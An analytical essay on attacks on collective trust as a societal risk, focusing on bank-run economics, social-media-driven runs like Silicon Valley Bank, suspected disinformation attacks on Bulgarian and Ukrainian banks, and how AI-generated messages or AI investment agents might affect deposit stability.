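# Attacks on collective trust as a catastrophic risk

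## What an attack on collective trust is

An attack on collective trust is an attempt to make people stop relying on something they rely on together, such as a bank, a credit score or an election count. An attacker can also build up reliance that nothing supports and that later fails. Collective trust means that many people rely on the same institutions, scores and facts, each partly because others do. Security analysts began to write about collective trust as a distinct target in the late 2010s, and some researchers now ask whether an adversary, human or AI, could bring a society to catastrophe this way without using force.

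### Why strangers can rely on one another

The security technologist Bruce Schneier, in *AI and Trust* (2023), distinguishes interpersonal trust, which rests on knowing a particular person, from social trust, which is the ability to trust strangers. In his example, someone sending a parcel across town can ask a friend to take it, or pay the post office and know nothing about the person who carries it. The posted parcel arrives because laws and technical systems make the carrier's behaviour predictable. Schneier uses "social trust" to mean only this confidence that people will behave predictably.

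He lists four supports for trust: morals, reputation, law and security technology. Morals and reputation work between people who have some connection, while law and technology also work between strangers and so can support trust in a much larger society. For example, a saver deposits wages in a bank without meeting its managers, a passenger gets into a car because the driver has a good rating, a small firm signs a contract with a foreign buyer because a court will enforce it, and a family leaves home because a news service reports a flood warning.

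Some of this reliance doesn't depend on what other people think. A restaurant kitchen is clean or dirty regardless of the other diners' opinion of it. Money, by contrast, depends on other people accepting it. In a talk transcribed by The Singju Post, the psychologist Steven Pinker says he would take a piece of paper in exchange for an old chair because his grocer will accept the paper, and the grocer will accept it because a supplier will. A bank depends partly on its own soundness and partly on what its customers expect of each other. Even one with honest managers and good loans can collapse if enough customers ask for their money at once, because it has lent out much of what they deposited, as the magazine Rationale notes in discussing Pinker's work. Economists call a run self-fulfilling when each person's withdrawal is rational only because he or she expects the others to withdraw. News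 also depends partly on what other people believe, since a flood warning can be true and the evacuation will still go badly unless most of the street believes it.

Common knowledge keeps such reliance in place. *The problem with common knowledge*, a review of Pinker's book on the subject, gives his definition: A knows something and B knows it, A knows that B knows it, B knows that A knows it, and so on without end. The Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge* gives the example of someone who makes fun of a coworker and suspects that he overheard. Both can pretend that nothing happened until each has seen the other notice. Similarly, a saver with private doubts about a bank may well leave the money there until a queue forms outside. An attacker can therefore start a run by changing what savers expect other savers to do, without convincing anyone that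 the bank is unsound.

The American fuel shortage of May 2021 was partly like this. A criminal gang, DarkSide, shut down the Colonial Pipeline for ransom, and drivers rushed to fill their tanks and even plastic bags with fuel. Jacquelyn Schneider (2022), in *A World Without Trust*, calls the shortage artificial because, in her account, the attack had only a limited effect on the company's ability to supply its customers. "Artificial" may be a little strong, since the pipeline carries about 45 percent of the East Coast's fuel and drivers had some reason to worry. Nothing in her account suggests that the gang wanted to cause a panic.

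### Attackers, accidents and earned distrust

Whether somebody wanted the panic matters because an adversary can adapt to the target's defences. A threat model states who attacks, what they target, by what steps, and with what result. A cyclist makes a rough one when buying a lock, since a cheap cable will stop a passer-by but not two people with a van and a power tool. *Narrative Integrity Risk* (Beall, Blask and Reynolds, 2026) applies this thinking to finance. Most corporate risks are hazards, impersonal events to which an analyst can attach a probability. When an opponent adapts, the likelihood of harm depends on what the defender does, so the familiar formula of likelihood times impact stops working. The argument is sound within its scope, but two of the paper's three authors hold senior posts at QuietWire, which works in this field.

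The last part of a threat model, the result, is often the vaguest. Here, a catastrophe means harm so widespread and severe that a society cannot repair it by its ordinary means. It would be a catastrophe if hauliers across a country stopped delivering food for months because none of them expected to be paid, but not if a petrol station ran out of fuel for a weekend.

Trust can also fall without an attacker. People often confuse deliberate attacks with declines that nobody intends and with distrust that an institution has earned. Elizabeth Seger's *Exploring epistemic security* (2022) gives a small example of unintended harm. In 2017 two men began shouting on an Underground platform at Oxford Circus in London, when the area was full of Christmas shoppers and the official terrorist threat level was "severe". False reports of gunshots spread on Twitter and the crowd stampeded. Earned distrust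 is more ordinary. *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security* (Seger, 2026) points out that IT failures at British banks have lowered public confidence in them. Customers who think less of a bank after its app stops working are responding to a real fault.

It is hard to tell whether real cases are attacks. In 2019, some Metro Bank customers withdrew their money after rumours spread on WhatsApp that the bank was in trouble. The bank was solvent, but the rumours drew on a real fall in its share price. Seger does not say who started them. They may have come from an enemy of the bank or from worried customers passing on what they had heard, and the queue to withdraw money would have looked the same in both cases.

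Whether someone intended the distrust is a separate question from whether the distrust fits the evidence. A hostile government that leaks genuine documents intends harm, but some of the distrust that follows may be deserved. Manufactured distrust goes beyond what an institution's conduct supports, and people can aim it at good evidence as easily as at institutions. Seger reports that a Malaysian cabinet minister escaped blame through claims that a video was fake. In such a case, manufactured doubt about the recording may prevent distrust that the politician deserved.

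If a bank or a ministry mistakes earned distrust for an attack, it will try to improve its messaging instead of its conduct, and it may start to treat honest critics as enemies. A poll cannot show whether distrust is earned. Seger cites a finding that only 43 percent of Britons believe the government is trustworthy, but foreign propaganda, a bad economy or the government's own record could have produced that figure.

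### Where the idea came from

*Trust War* (Pollard, Segal and Devost, 2018) argued that eroding trust was becoming the main goal of cyberattacks. Attacks on the oil company Saudi Aramco in 2012 and on Sony Pictures in 2014 had also damaged trust, but only as a side effect. The paper argued that attacks on trust cost less to mount than destructive ones and are harder to detect and recover from. American officials had for years expected serious cyberattacks to resemble bombing. In 2012 Leon Panetta, then Secretary of Defense, warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" with derailed trains and lethal chemicals. But *Trust War* counted only one known operation that had done physical damage, the Stuxnet software that wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant.

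Their most developed scenario concerns a clearing house, which stands between the two sides of a securities trade and steps in if one of them defaults. Suppose intruders alter its records. The operators must take it offline while analysts separate real entries from false ones. Meanwhile, banks cannot rely on the parts of their balance sheets that came from it, and firms along the chain of payments no longer know what they owe or whether the other side can pay. Before staff can repair the data by comparing it with earlier copies, if any exist, the whole payment community must agree on which copy is right.

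Pollard and colleagues say that no trust attack on the financial system had occurred when they wrote, and their real cases come from politics. One is the theft and publication of Democratic Party emails in 2016. The other began in May 2017, when, according to American intelligence officials, hackers from the United Arab Emirates planted false quotations from Qatar's ruler on Qatari government news sites. The Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Bahrain and Egypt then broke off relations with Qatar. If the officials are right, the Emirati government's pretext was invented by hackers from its own country. That is good evidence that a forgery can help a state that already wants a quarrel, but weaker evidence that a forgery can destroy trust between parties who had it. Pollard and colleagues call trust attacks only "seemingly effective".

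Schneider, a fellow at the Hoover Institution, extended the argument four years later. She defines trust as firm belief in the reliability of someone or something, and says it is valuable because it lets people delegate. Small, closed groups can rely on "particularized" trust, which covers only people they know, but markets, elections and alliances need "generalized" trust, which extends to strangers and procedures. Her list of what depends on trust is longer than the one in *Trust War* and includes property and marriage records, a commander's confidence that a weapon will work, and one state's belief that another is not about to attack.

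Schneider's main contribution was to describe the harm as gradual, like termites eating the foundations of a house, rather than as one great blow. Researchers on AI risk have a related notion, accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms weaken a society until an ordinary shock breaks it. Schneider concludes that states should build systems that keep working after an attack gets through, since they cannot stop every one. But gradual harm is hard to attribute to attacks, because trust can wear away for many reasons. Schneider herself writes that the divisions in American communities were festering before the pandemic or the internet sped them up, and her essay gives no way to tell how much of the damage came from attacks and how much from other causes.

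A separate line of work had started in Britain, among people who study catastrophic risk. *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* (Seger, Avin and colleagues, 2020), a report for the Alan Turing Institute, set out the idea of epistemic security, which is a society's ability to keep producing, sharing and acting on reliable information when someone interferes with it. The report came out in the first year of COVID-19, when false claims about cures and masks were making a common response harder. It was new in proposing to protect the whole process by which people find things out and decide whom to believe, rather than just the machines and data that cybersecurity guards.

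The report also considers a wider range of causes. Seger and colleagues write of "adversaries and blunderers" because someone who spreads a falsehood by mistake can disrupt a decision as badly as someone who does it on purpose. They add causes that involve no falsehood, such as the amount of information competing for attention and the growth of closed communities that reject unwelcome facts. They warn against treating these as separate faults, each with its own fix, because a remedy for one can make another worse. This breadth is useful to people who want to prevent harm of any origin, but less so to an investigator who needs to know whether an attack is under way.

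*Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?*, a paper in Stanford University's online repository, applies the idea to global catastrophic risk (GCR). Its argument depends on a rising "threshold level of epistemic security", which a society could fall short of even if its information were no worse than before. The argument does not require the present situation to be especially bad or threats to get much worse.

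The method of the British work has stayed much the same. In September 2025 the think tank Demos and a Turing Institute centre brought together 30 experts to develop four imagined crises, one of them a collapse of confidence in British banks. In it, hostile states spend a long time spreading exaggerated reports about the banks. Small but real thefts from accounts come to light, propagandists present them as proof of a cover-up, and official reassurance stops working. Customers rush to move their money, the banking apps fail under the load, and when one bank needs help from the Treasury, the public takes this as confirmation. Seger argues that the only reason this hasn't happened is that the right factors have not yet coincided. That is possible, but adequate defences at the banks would also explain why no such crisis has occurred. Workshops of this kind can show that each step is plausible,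 but not how likely the whole sequence is.

### Three targets and two patterns

Most of this literature concerns two targets, financial confidence and shared belief about facts and institutions. Reputation scores should count as a third, because people increasingly rely on them where they once relied on personal acquaintance. Schneier observes that a borrower used to need a relationship with a banker, but now an algorithm decides whether to lend.

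The three fail in different ways. Financial confidence can collapse very quickly, because a frightened depositor can withdraw money at once, which gives other depositors a reason to be afraid. A score can become unreliable without anyone noticing, because a driver's 4.9 stars look the same after the ratings have stopped meaning anything. Shared belief can fail even if nobody believes a falsehood. Seger imagines a text message that warns of a nuclear strike on the nearest city. Months of news about tension between nuclear powers make the warning believable, but the recipient also knows that many social media accounts are bots and can't tell whether the message is real. If the warning is genuine, that doubt alone could be deadly.

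The targets are also connected. At Metro Bank a false belief that spread through a messaging app became a loss of deposits.

The more familiar pattern is a sudden blow to trust that people already hold with good reason. The altered clearing house and the imagined British bank crisis are both examples, though in the bank crisis a long period of Schneider's termites comes before the blow.

The other pattern is the slow building of false trust. *Trust War* and Schneider's essay hardly discuss it. The clearest description is in *Don't let people buy credit with borrowed funds*, a post about fraud on the forum LessWrong. It describes a cycle in which someone gains control of other people's resources, spends part of them on looking creditworthy, and uses that appearance to gain control of more. The cycle repeats until a shock makes people look again and the scheme collapses. The post's examples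 include Enron, the blood-testing company Theranos and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which in this account used its customers' deposits to build a reputation for safety that attracted more deposits.

For the loop to continue, each borrowed dollar, once spent, must let the borrower raise more than one new dollar. Each round then looks like growth but makes the final loss larger. As a simplified case, suppose each dollar spent on appearances brings in *r* new dollars, and the schemer spends everything each time. After *n* rounds the schemer holds *rⁿ* dollars and owes 1 + *r* + *r*² + … + *rⁿ*. If *r* is 1.5, then after ten rounds the first borrowed dollar has turned into about 58 dollars in hand and about 171 dollars of debt.

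Commenters on the post objected that honest newcomers must also spend money to become known, and that the whole difficulty is telling wasteful spending from productive spending. The post's author accepts that this is very hard in practice. The difficulty matters for anyone trying to spot the pattern early, because trust is high while it is under way, and a survey taken then would find high trust.

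Fraud of this kind is not strictly an attack on collective trust. The people who ran FTX and Theranos had good reason to keep their schemes going, and the collapse ruined them along with their backers. The post doesn't describe an adversary who wants the collapse, but one could use the same five steps without fearing the last, and might even choose when it happens.

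## Bank runs and market panics started by false information

Banks are the best-understood target for an attack on collective trust, because economists can calculate when a depositor should join a run. The standard account is Diamond and Dybvig's 1983 paper, *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, in which a run causes damage itself and isn't just a symptom of other trouble. Douglas Diamond later rewrote the argument using a hundred depositors, so readers can check it by hand.

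### When it pays to join a run

Diamond's *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (2007) gives an example in which a hundred people each deposit 1 in a bank. The bank buys an investment that doubles in value if held to the end but fetches only its original cost if sold early. Each depositor has a one in four chance of needing cash early, perhaps because of a lost job or a broken boiler, so 25 people will need it, but nobody knows beforehand which 25. The bank promises 1.28 to anyone who withdraws early.

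If only those 25 withdraw, the bank sells 32 of its 100 units to pay them 1.28 each. The remaining 68 units double to 136, so the other 75 depositors get about 1.81 each.

People who held the investment themselves would get 1 by selling early or 2 by waiting. The bank pays slightly less on average (1.68 against 1.75), but it pays more to people who need their money early. Diamond assumes that savers dislike risk enough to accept this trade, and 1.28 is the early payment that suits them best. This promise also makes the bank fragile, because each early withdrawal takes out 1.28 when the investment behind it is worth only 1, and the people who wait bear the difference.

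Suppose that a fraction *f* of the depositors withdraw early. Each one who waits then receives

2(1 − 1.28*f*) / (1 − *f*).

The table applies this formula to different numbers of withdrawals.

| Early withdrawals, out of 100 | Amount each waiting depositor receives |
|---|---|
| 25 | 1.81 |
| 40 | 1.63 |
| 56 | 1.29 |
| 57 | 1.26 |
| 70 | 0.69 |
| 78 | 0.01 |

Waiting pays more than the 1.28 from withdrawing early until *f* reaches 0.5625, so a depositor who doesn't need cash should leave her money in the bank if she expects 56 withdrawals and take it out if she expects 57. If all 100 depositors try to withdraw, the bank sells everything for 100, pays 78 of them in full and has almost nothing for the other 22. The run also reduces the depositors' total payout to 100, from the 168 they would share if only 25 withdrew early.

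The bank is equally sound in both cases, so the run is purely self-fulfilling. Twenty-five people were going to withdraw anyway, so a rumour can start a run only if it makes each depositor expect at least 32 of the other 75 to panic. A small shift in expectations isn't enough, because, as Diamond points out, someone who expects 27 withdrawals will behave just like someone who expects 25. If depositors start out calm, the alarm has to be close to common knowledge among them to cause a run.

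A newspaper story can start a bank run even if it is wrong. Diamond gives the example of a report that a bank is doing badly, which many readers know to be inaccurate. They may still withdraw their money because they think other people will act on the story. This makes a rumour hard to correct, since a denial that convinces every reader could still fail if readers don't know that it convinced the others. Diamond mentions that banks used to build large lobbies or employ fast tellers to keep queues off the street, where passers-by would take them for a run.

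Real depositors are rarely certain about what others will do, and a small extension of Diamond's numbers shows how likely a run must seem before withdrawing makes sense. Suppose a saver cares only about her average payoff and thinks there will be either a full run or none. If she waits, she gets 1.81 if there is no run and nothing if there is one. If she withdraws, she gets 1.28 if there is no run. In a run, she has a 78 percent chance of being paid before the bank runs out of money, which is worth about 1 on average. She should withdraw once she thinks a run is more than about 35 percent likely, so a rumour can start a run even among people who think one probably won't happen. A more cautious saver would withdraw at a lower probability.

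### Why the bank's strength matters

Diamond and Dybvig's model cannot be used to calculate how likely a run is. Goldstein and Pauzner made this possible in *Demand-Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs* by changing what depositors know. In their version, the chance that the bank's investment succeeds depends on underlying economic conditions, called fundamentals. Each depositor has a private estimate of those conditions that is slightly too high or too low.

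At the extremes, depositors needn't think about one another. If conditions are bad enough, a depositor should withdraw even if everyone else who can wait does so. If they are good enough, she should wait whatever the others do. (To get this second range, Goldstein and Pauzner assume that in the very best conditions the bank can sell its investments early for their full value.)

A depositor whose estimate falls just outside the bad range would stay if the others stayed, but she knows that some of them have slightly lower estimates and will certainly withdraw. That can be enough to make her withdraw too. Depositors with slightly better estimates than hers then face the same worry, and so on upwards. Similar reasoning works downwards from the good range, giving depositors with lower estimates a reason to stay. Goldstein and Pauzner prove that only one outcome is possible, in which depositors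 who can wait withdraw if their estimates fall below a certain threshold and stay if they are above it.

Most of the runs below the threshold are still panics, because the depositors would have left their money in if they had expected others to do the same. The bank's weakness matters mainly because depositors use it to predict what the others will do. The threshold also rises with the amount the bank promises to people who withdraw early, so promising more makes a run more likely.

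In this model, a rumour is most dangerous to a bank that is already close to the threshold and should fail against one far above it. This makes attacks harder to identify, because if lies succeed mostly against weak banks, the effects of most successful lies will be hard to separate from those of distrust the bank has earned.

Two of the model's assumptions favour the bank, however. The model assumes that depositors' errors cancel out, but a successful lie pushes many people's estimates the same way and could make a sound bank look like a failing one. It also assumes that depositors' information is private. A story on every phone in the country is public, and each reader knows that the others have probably seen it, which brings back the problem of Diamond's newspaper. A strong bank is safer than a weak one, but a convincing enough lie could still hurt it.

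Depositors do seem to act on both motives. A 2019 study of a large Greek bank by Artavanis and colleagues, cited in *Risky Tweets in Quiet Times* (Gam, Liu and Xu, 2026), attributed about two thirds of withdrawals to the bank's worsening condition and the rest to changed expectations about other depositors.

Gam and colleagues studied American banks between 2009 and 2022, a period that mostly fell between banking crises. They counted the tweets that mentioned each bank's parent company by its stock market symbol, sorted the banks into thirds by how often they were mentioned, and examined how deposits changed after poor profits. They found a difference in "non-core" deposits, the less stable part of a bank's funding, which excludes ordinary current accounts and most insured savings. These deposits were 74 percent more sensitive to profits at the most discussed banks than at the least discussed.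 If a little-discussed bank lost $100 million of these deposits after a fall in profits, a much-discussed bank of the same size would lose about $174 million after the same fall.

Twitter attention made no such difference when profits were better than normal. It also made no difference to core deposits, probably because insurance protects those customers or because changing banks is inconvenient. The effect was larger at banks with few assets they could sell quickly, as the theory predicts, and when tweets got more likes and retweets.

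The banks discussed most on Twitter may have differed from the others in other ways. Gam and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing similar banks and by using Twitter's decision in November 2017 to double the maximum length of a tweet, which increased discussion of banks that had previously attracted little. The result held both times. But the study covers attention of every kind, most of it presumably honest, so it doesn't directly measure how well a lie would work. It does suggest that most ordinary insured savers would be slow to move their money if an attacker frightened them.

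### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which failed on 10 March 2023, relied heavily on deposits above the insurance limit. Its customers were mostly technology start-ups and venture capital investors, who knew one another and shared news quickly. Diamond had suggested that a bank is safer if its depositors don't all watch the same source of information, but this bank's depositors nearly did. The bank's long-term bonds had lost value as interest rates rose, and an attempt to raise new capital failed. Depositors then withdrew $42 billion in ten hours, according to Reuters' *Global watchdog to report in October on how social media fuels bank* (2024).

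Patrick McHenry, who chaired the House Financial Services Committee, called the March 2023 run on Silicon Valley Bank "the first Twitter fueled bank run". *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst* (Cookson, Fox and colleagues, 2023) tested that idea with about 5.4 million tweets about listed banks, posted between January 2020 and mid-March 2023. It used falls in share prices as a substitute for withdrawals because it had no hourly figures for them. In the June 2023 draft, the third of banks that people had tweeted about most before the run lost 6.6 percentage points more of their stock market value in the first two weeks of March than the other banks did. By August 2025 the researchers had revised the estimate to 4.3 points.

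The difference was greatest among banks with both large investment losses and many uninsured deposits. Among these, the banks with the most Twitter activity lost about 30 percent of their value, compared with about 15 percent for those with little. So Twitter seems to have made existing weaknesses worse, which is roughly what one would expect from Goldstein and Pauzner's model.

Cookson and colleagues found that a burst of tweets about a bank in the previous four hours predicted further losses in its shares, even after they allowed for earlier price falls. This suggests that people weren't tweeting only because the shares were falling. Early posts about Silicon Valley Bank used its stock market symbol, which suggests that they came from investors. Posts using the bank's ordinary name surged later that day, at about the time the start-up community joined in. Depositors therefore seem to have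 learned of the trouble from investors. Bad news could still have reached everyone by other routes and caused both the tweets and the losses.

In their 2023 draft, Cookson and colleagues reported that negative tweets led to immediate falls in share prices during the run. In the 2025 version, they find that negative sentiment did not make banks more vulnerable, but the amount of attention did, especially when users shared tweets widely. Gam and colleagues find that negative tone had some effect on deposits in calmer years, but the effect of attention was more than three times as large. Both results fit the idea that depositors watch one another. Readers of a widely shared post know that many others have seen it, and that may matter more than how gloomy it is. Even a correction might then do some harm by drawing attention to the rumour, although neither study tested corrections.

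Silicon Valley Bank's collapse is weaker evidence that false information can cause a run than people sometimes suggest, because the bank really had lost money and failed to raise capital. Cookson and colleagues found clear examples of misinformation spreading during the run, but also a good deal of accurate information. The case shows how quickly connected depositors can react to bad news about a weak bank, but it is still unclear whether they would have reacted the same way to an invented story about a strong one.

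The speed of the March 2023 runs was new. The Financial Stability Board's *Depositor Behaviour and Interest Rate and Liquidity Risks in the Financial System* (2024) used a survey of more than 70 banks to compare the runs of 2022 and 2023 with earlier ones. In the three fastest runs of March 2023, banks lost between 20 and 30 percent of their deposits in a day, compared with an average of about 1 percent in past runs. The median total loss was also higher, at 24 percent of deposits compared with 10 percent in the past. Silicon Valley Bank would have lost more than 80 percent of its deposits if it had paid every withdrawal its customers requested.

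The speed of withdrawals matters because a bank needs time to answer a false claim. Suppose a bank has cash and easily sold assets worth 20 percent of its deposits. If depositors withdraw 1 percent of deposits a day, the bank has nearly three weeks to publish its accounts, find a buyer or arrange a loan from the central bank. If they withdraw 25 percent a day, it runs out of money before the first day is over. The Board concluded that in a few of the recent cases no amount of ready money would have saved the bank.

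The Board was more cautious about the role of social media. It found some evidence that social media influenced the run at Silicon Valley Bank, and noted that negative posts accompanied the withdrawals at Credit Suisse. But the depositors at the centre of these runs were companies and rich individuals, who have other sources of information, and corporate treasurers watch share and bond prices for signs of trouble. The Board said that rumours had played a part in past runs, and thought that false rumours could speed up a future one.

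Its historical comparison also misses banks that survived a run without publicity, because authorities chose which runs to report and relied largely on public information. Those cases are needed to show how often a rumour starts and then fades.

### Suspected attacks in Bulgaria and Ukraine

The closest thing to a successful attack of this kind took place in Bulgaria in June 2014. Corporate Commercial Bank, one of the country's largest, suffered a run after its main shareholder fell out publicly with a powerful politician and businessman. The central bank took control of it on 20 June. A week later, anonymous texts and emails warned that First Investment Bank was in trouble too. Its customers withdrew about 800 million leva (roughly €400 million) in one day.

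The Bulgarian central bank said there had been an organised attempt to destabilise the country through its banks, and the police made arrests. The European Commission then approved 3.3 billion leva of state support for the banking system. The run stopped, and First Investment Bank survived.

The messages reached people who had just watched another large bank, Corporate Commercial Bank, close, so the episode doesn't prove that a few messages can empty a bank on their own. Auditors later found enormous losses in Corporate Commercial's loan book, and it lost its licence that November. A depositor at First Investment Bank could not tell from a text message whether her own bank was also failing or was sound. But she had good reason to expect other people to be frightened, which in Diamond's model is enough to start a run. The arrests do not establish who was behind the messages or what they wanted.

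A 2022 attack on Ukrainian banks had a more clearly identified attacker and a much weaker effect. On 15 February, nine days before Russia's full-scale invasion, a flood of internet traffic disrupted the websites and apps of PrivatBank and Oschadbank, two of the country's largest banks, and the website of the defence ministry. Some PrivatBank customers also received texts saying its cash machines had stopped working, which the Ukrainian police said was false. Within days, the American and British governments blamed Russian military intelligence for the flood of traffic.

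The real fault made the false text more believable, because a customer who read it and opened her banking app might well have found the app down. However, the services came back within hours and no general run followed.

There may have been no run because anyone near a cash machine could check the claim by using the machine, whereas a claim that a bank is insolvent is harder to check. Both banks belonged to the state, so customers may also have expected the government to stand behind them. Ukrainians had been hearing for weeks that Russia might try something like this, so they may have suspected that it sent the texts and been less inclined to believe them. One case isn't enough to tell which of these explanations is right. The attackers may also have wanted to cause irritation or test the banks' defences, in which case the absence of a run was not a failure.

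### Why prices recovered after a false report

A false report can move financial markets faster than it moves depositors, but the damage may be much briefer. On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and announced that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. A group called the Syrian Electronic Army claimed responsibility. American share prices fell by about 1 percent almost at once, taking more than $100 billion off the value of the country's largest companies. The Associated Press and the White House denied the report, and prices recovered within minutes.

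Part of the explanation is that the lie was easy to check, because dozens of reporters work at the White House and none of them had heard an explosion. Shares and deposits also give people different reasons to act on the truth. An investor who knows that a report is false can buy shares cheaply from frightened sellers and profit when the price recovers. Her purchases push the price back up, and she doesn't need anyone else's cooperation.

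A depositor who knows that a rumour about her bank is false earns nothing extra by leaving her money there. If the other depositors stay, she gets the return she would have had anyway. If they withdraw their money, she may lose everything, so it may be sensible to withdraw hers too, even though she knows the rumour is false.

The harm from a bank run also lasts longer. When a share price falls for three minutes, the company still has its factories and customers afterwards. A bank in a run has to sell its assets for less than they would eventually have been worth, and it may call in loans from firms that then have to interrupt their work. A correction the next morning cannot reverse those sales, so a panic in Diamond's example reduces 168 to 100 even if everyone later agrees it was a mistake.

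The distinction isn't absolute, because banks also have shares. The false rumours about Metro Bank in 2019 drew on a real fall in its share price, and the first posts about Silicon Valley Bank used its stock market symbol. A hoax that briefly lowered a bank's share price might give depositors a real fall to worry about. Automatic trading programs like those that reacted to the false tweet in 2013 would make the price fall very quickly. But depositors would have to act in the few minutes before the price recovered, or stay worried afterwards.

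### What people say they would do

In February 2025 two British organisations, the campaign group Say No to Disinfo and the communications firm Fenimore Harper, tried to measure the risk. They used AI to produce false messages saying that customers' money was not safe and showed them to people with British bank accounts. About a third said they were extremely likely to move their money after seeing such messages, and a further 27 percent somewhat likely. The organisations used these answers, typical account balances and the price of social media advertising to estimate that £10 of advertising could move as much as £1 million in deposits.

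The survey shows that AI can cheaply produce plausible messages about a bank and that many people find them worrying, but the £1 million figure deserves much less confidence. If the average customer who acted on the message moved £10,000, a hundred people would have to move their money because of £10 worth of advertisements. If £10 bought 2,000 views, one view in 20 would have to lead to a transfer. Ordinary advertisements rarely get such a response, even for actions much easier than changing banks.

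The main problem is that saying one would move money takes no effort, whereas moving it means opening or finding another account, making the transfer, and perhaps reorganising salary and bills. In the meantime, a customer may see the bank's denial, ask a relative or remember that insurance covers her balance. Survey respondents are also asked to read the message, while someone on a bus may scroll past it. Gam and colleagues' results, which come from deposits that people actually moved, also suggest that customers don't readily move their money. Core deposits barely reacted to poor profits, however much people were tweeting.

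But the survey could also understate the danger. Each person answered alone, without seeing a queue outside the branch or a group chat full of friends who had already withdrawn their money. If people mainly respond to what others are doing, a question about a single message leaves out the main influence on their decision. A customer might sincerely say she would ignore the message, then withdraw her money when her neighbours did.

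A proper test would send a false warning to randomly chosen customers and compare their withdrawals with those of other customers. This would be irresponsible, because it could start a bank run. Researchers therefore have to rely on real cases, such as Metro Bank, and work out afterwards how much the rumour added to customers' fear.

### When software decides whether to withdraw

AI could make it easier to spread a false story. If software takes over decisions about where to keep money, an attacker might also be able to start a bank run without frightening any people. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) include both misinformation and malicious use among the ways AI could undermine financial stability.

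Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, studied how AI investors behave when each has to consider what the others will do. The article summarises their paper *Ex Machina* (2025) and appeared on the European Central Bank's website, but it represents only their own views. They simulated a mutual fund whose investors could redeem their shares or keep them. As with a bank, heavy redemptions leave less for those who stay. The fund always failed if economic conditions were bad enough, and it could survive even a total withdrawal if they were good enough. In between, each investor's best choice depended on what the others did.

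Some of the investors used Q-learning, a method in which a program tries different actions and keeps updating its estimate of the reward from each. These programs all redeemed, even when conditions were good enough for the fund to survive a full withdrawal. Anand and colleagues explain this through the "hot stove effect", in which a learner avoids an option after a bad experience with it, even when that option is now safe.

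In a simplified example with invented numbers, keeping the shares pays 2 four times out of five and nothing the fifth time, an average of 1.6, while redeeming always pays 1. A program has correctly learned that keeping them is worth 1.6. Then it gets nothing in one round and moves its estimate halfway towards zero, to 0.8. Redeeming now looks better, so the program seldom keeps its shares and seldom gets the good results that would correct the estimate. When many programs do this together, their redemptions lower the payoff from keeping shares, and the low estimate starts to look correct.

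Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, behaved differently. They never redeemed when conditions were strong. In the middle range they split, because some predicted that the others would stay and some predicted that they would leave. This happened even though the models were identical and had received the same instructions. Economic theory allows either outcome in that range, and the prompt did not favor one. When Anand and colleagues gave each model its own slightly inaccurate information about economic conditions, the models' predictions became more alike and they tended to take the same action. The Q-learning programs did not respond to this information.

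The experiments didn't include false information, but these results suggest that it could affect language models more than Q-learning programs. A rumour wouldn't directly affect a Q-learning program that ignores such signals, though the program might still redeem for no good reason. A language model does respond to what it reads, and in the simulations the extra information, which was imprecise but honest, helped the models to coordinate. If many models read the same false report, it might coordinate their withdrawals just as effectively. However, a model might also check the report against the bank's accounts in a few seconds, which most frightened customers don't do.

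The simulations differ greatly from a real bank run. The investors were copies of a few programs with no real money at stake, and the setting was a mutual fund, although Anand and colleagues argue that the same reasoning applies to banks. Newer language models may also behave differently from those in the experiment. The best-supported conclusion is that two kinds of AI can react in opposite ways to the same conditions, so a regulator who knows only that customers use AI can't predict much about how they will react.

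The question would become more relevant to ordinary banking if customers used software that moved their deposits for them. Such software might look for the best interest rate every night and transfer the money without asking. Anand and colleagues expect systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision to spread through finance soon, and they suggest that banks may need to know whether and how their customers use AI tools. Some national authorities had already told the Financial Stability Board that new technology may have made depositors more willing to move money in search of better rates.

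Much of the stability of ordinary deposits comes from insurance, but some of it probably comes from people leaving their money in an account because moving it is tedious, which helps a bank survive a bad week. An AI agent could move the money with no effort from the customer. In Diamond's example, 75 depositors could wait to withdraw, but waiting becomes a mistake once 32 of them withdraw early. If 40 of those 75 used the same agent, and it treated one false report as a reason to withdraw, a single decision would push the bank past that threshold. Customers deciding for themselves would need to reach the same conclusion separately, or at least hear about each other's decisions.

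The outcome would depend heavily on how the agents worked. An agent might reasonably ignore the report if its data showed that its customer's deposit was fully insured. Agents from different companies might also respond differently, which would slow a run. The greatest danger would come from a popular agent that controlled large uninsured balances, because customers who had never met could then withdraw together, as the close-knit depositors of Silicon Valley Bank did.

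## Credit bubbles as a slow attack

A rumour works best against a bank that is already weak, and banks often become weak while they are widely trusted. In a credit bubble, lending and asset prices rise together beyond what borrowers' incomes can support. An adversary could feed a bubble to build false trust, or try to burst one that others had created.

### How trust becomes credit

Suppose a bank will lend 80 percent of the price of a house. A family buys one for $200,000, with $40,000 of its own money and a $160,000 loan. Other buyers, also using loans, bid against each other, and a few years later the house sells for $250,000. The bank will now lend $200,000 against it, although potential buyers earn no more than before. The extra $40,000 of credit helps the next buyer pay the higher price, which then becomes evidence of what the house next door is worth.

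The bank's records seem to justify this lending. While house prices are rising, a borrower who loses her job can sell the house, repay the loan and keep the difference, so few loans go bad. A careful banker who looks at ten years of small losses may decide that mortgages are safe and ask for a smaller deposit. But the losses were small partly because prices rose, and prices rose partly because the bank kept lending, so continued lending makes mortgages look safer while the risk increases.

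In *The Financial Instability Hypothesis* (1992), the economist Hyman Minsky divided borrowers into three kinds according to how they pay their debts. Three landlords, for example, might each collect $15,000 a year after costs and borrow at 6 percent. The first owes $100,000, pays $6,000 in interest and has $9,000 left to reduce the loan. Minsky calls this hedge finance. The second owes $240,000. Her rent covers the $14,400 interest but leaves little to repay the loan, so she must replace it with a new one when it falls due. Minsky calls this speculative finance. The third owes $300,000, and his rent falls $3,000 short of the interest, so he has to borrow more or sell something. Minsky calls this Ponzi finance, after the swindler Charles Ponzi, although the borrower may be honest.

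Minsky argued that long periods of prosperity move an economy from hedge finance towards speculative and Ponzi finance. Borrowers who rely on new loans are exposed to any change in credit. If interest rates rise to 7 percent, the speculative landlord owes $16,800 a year in interest and becomes a Ponzi borrower without doing anything new.

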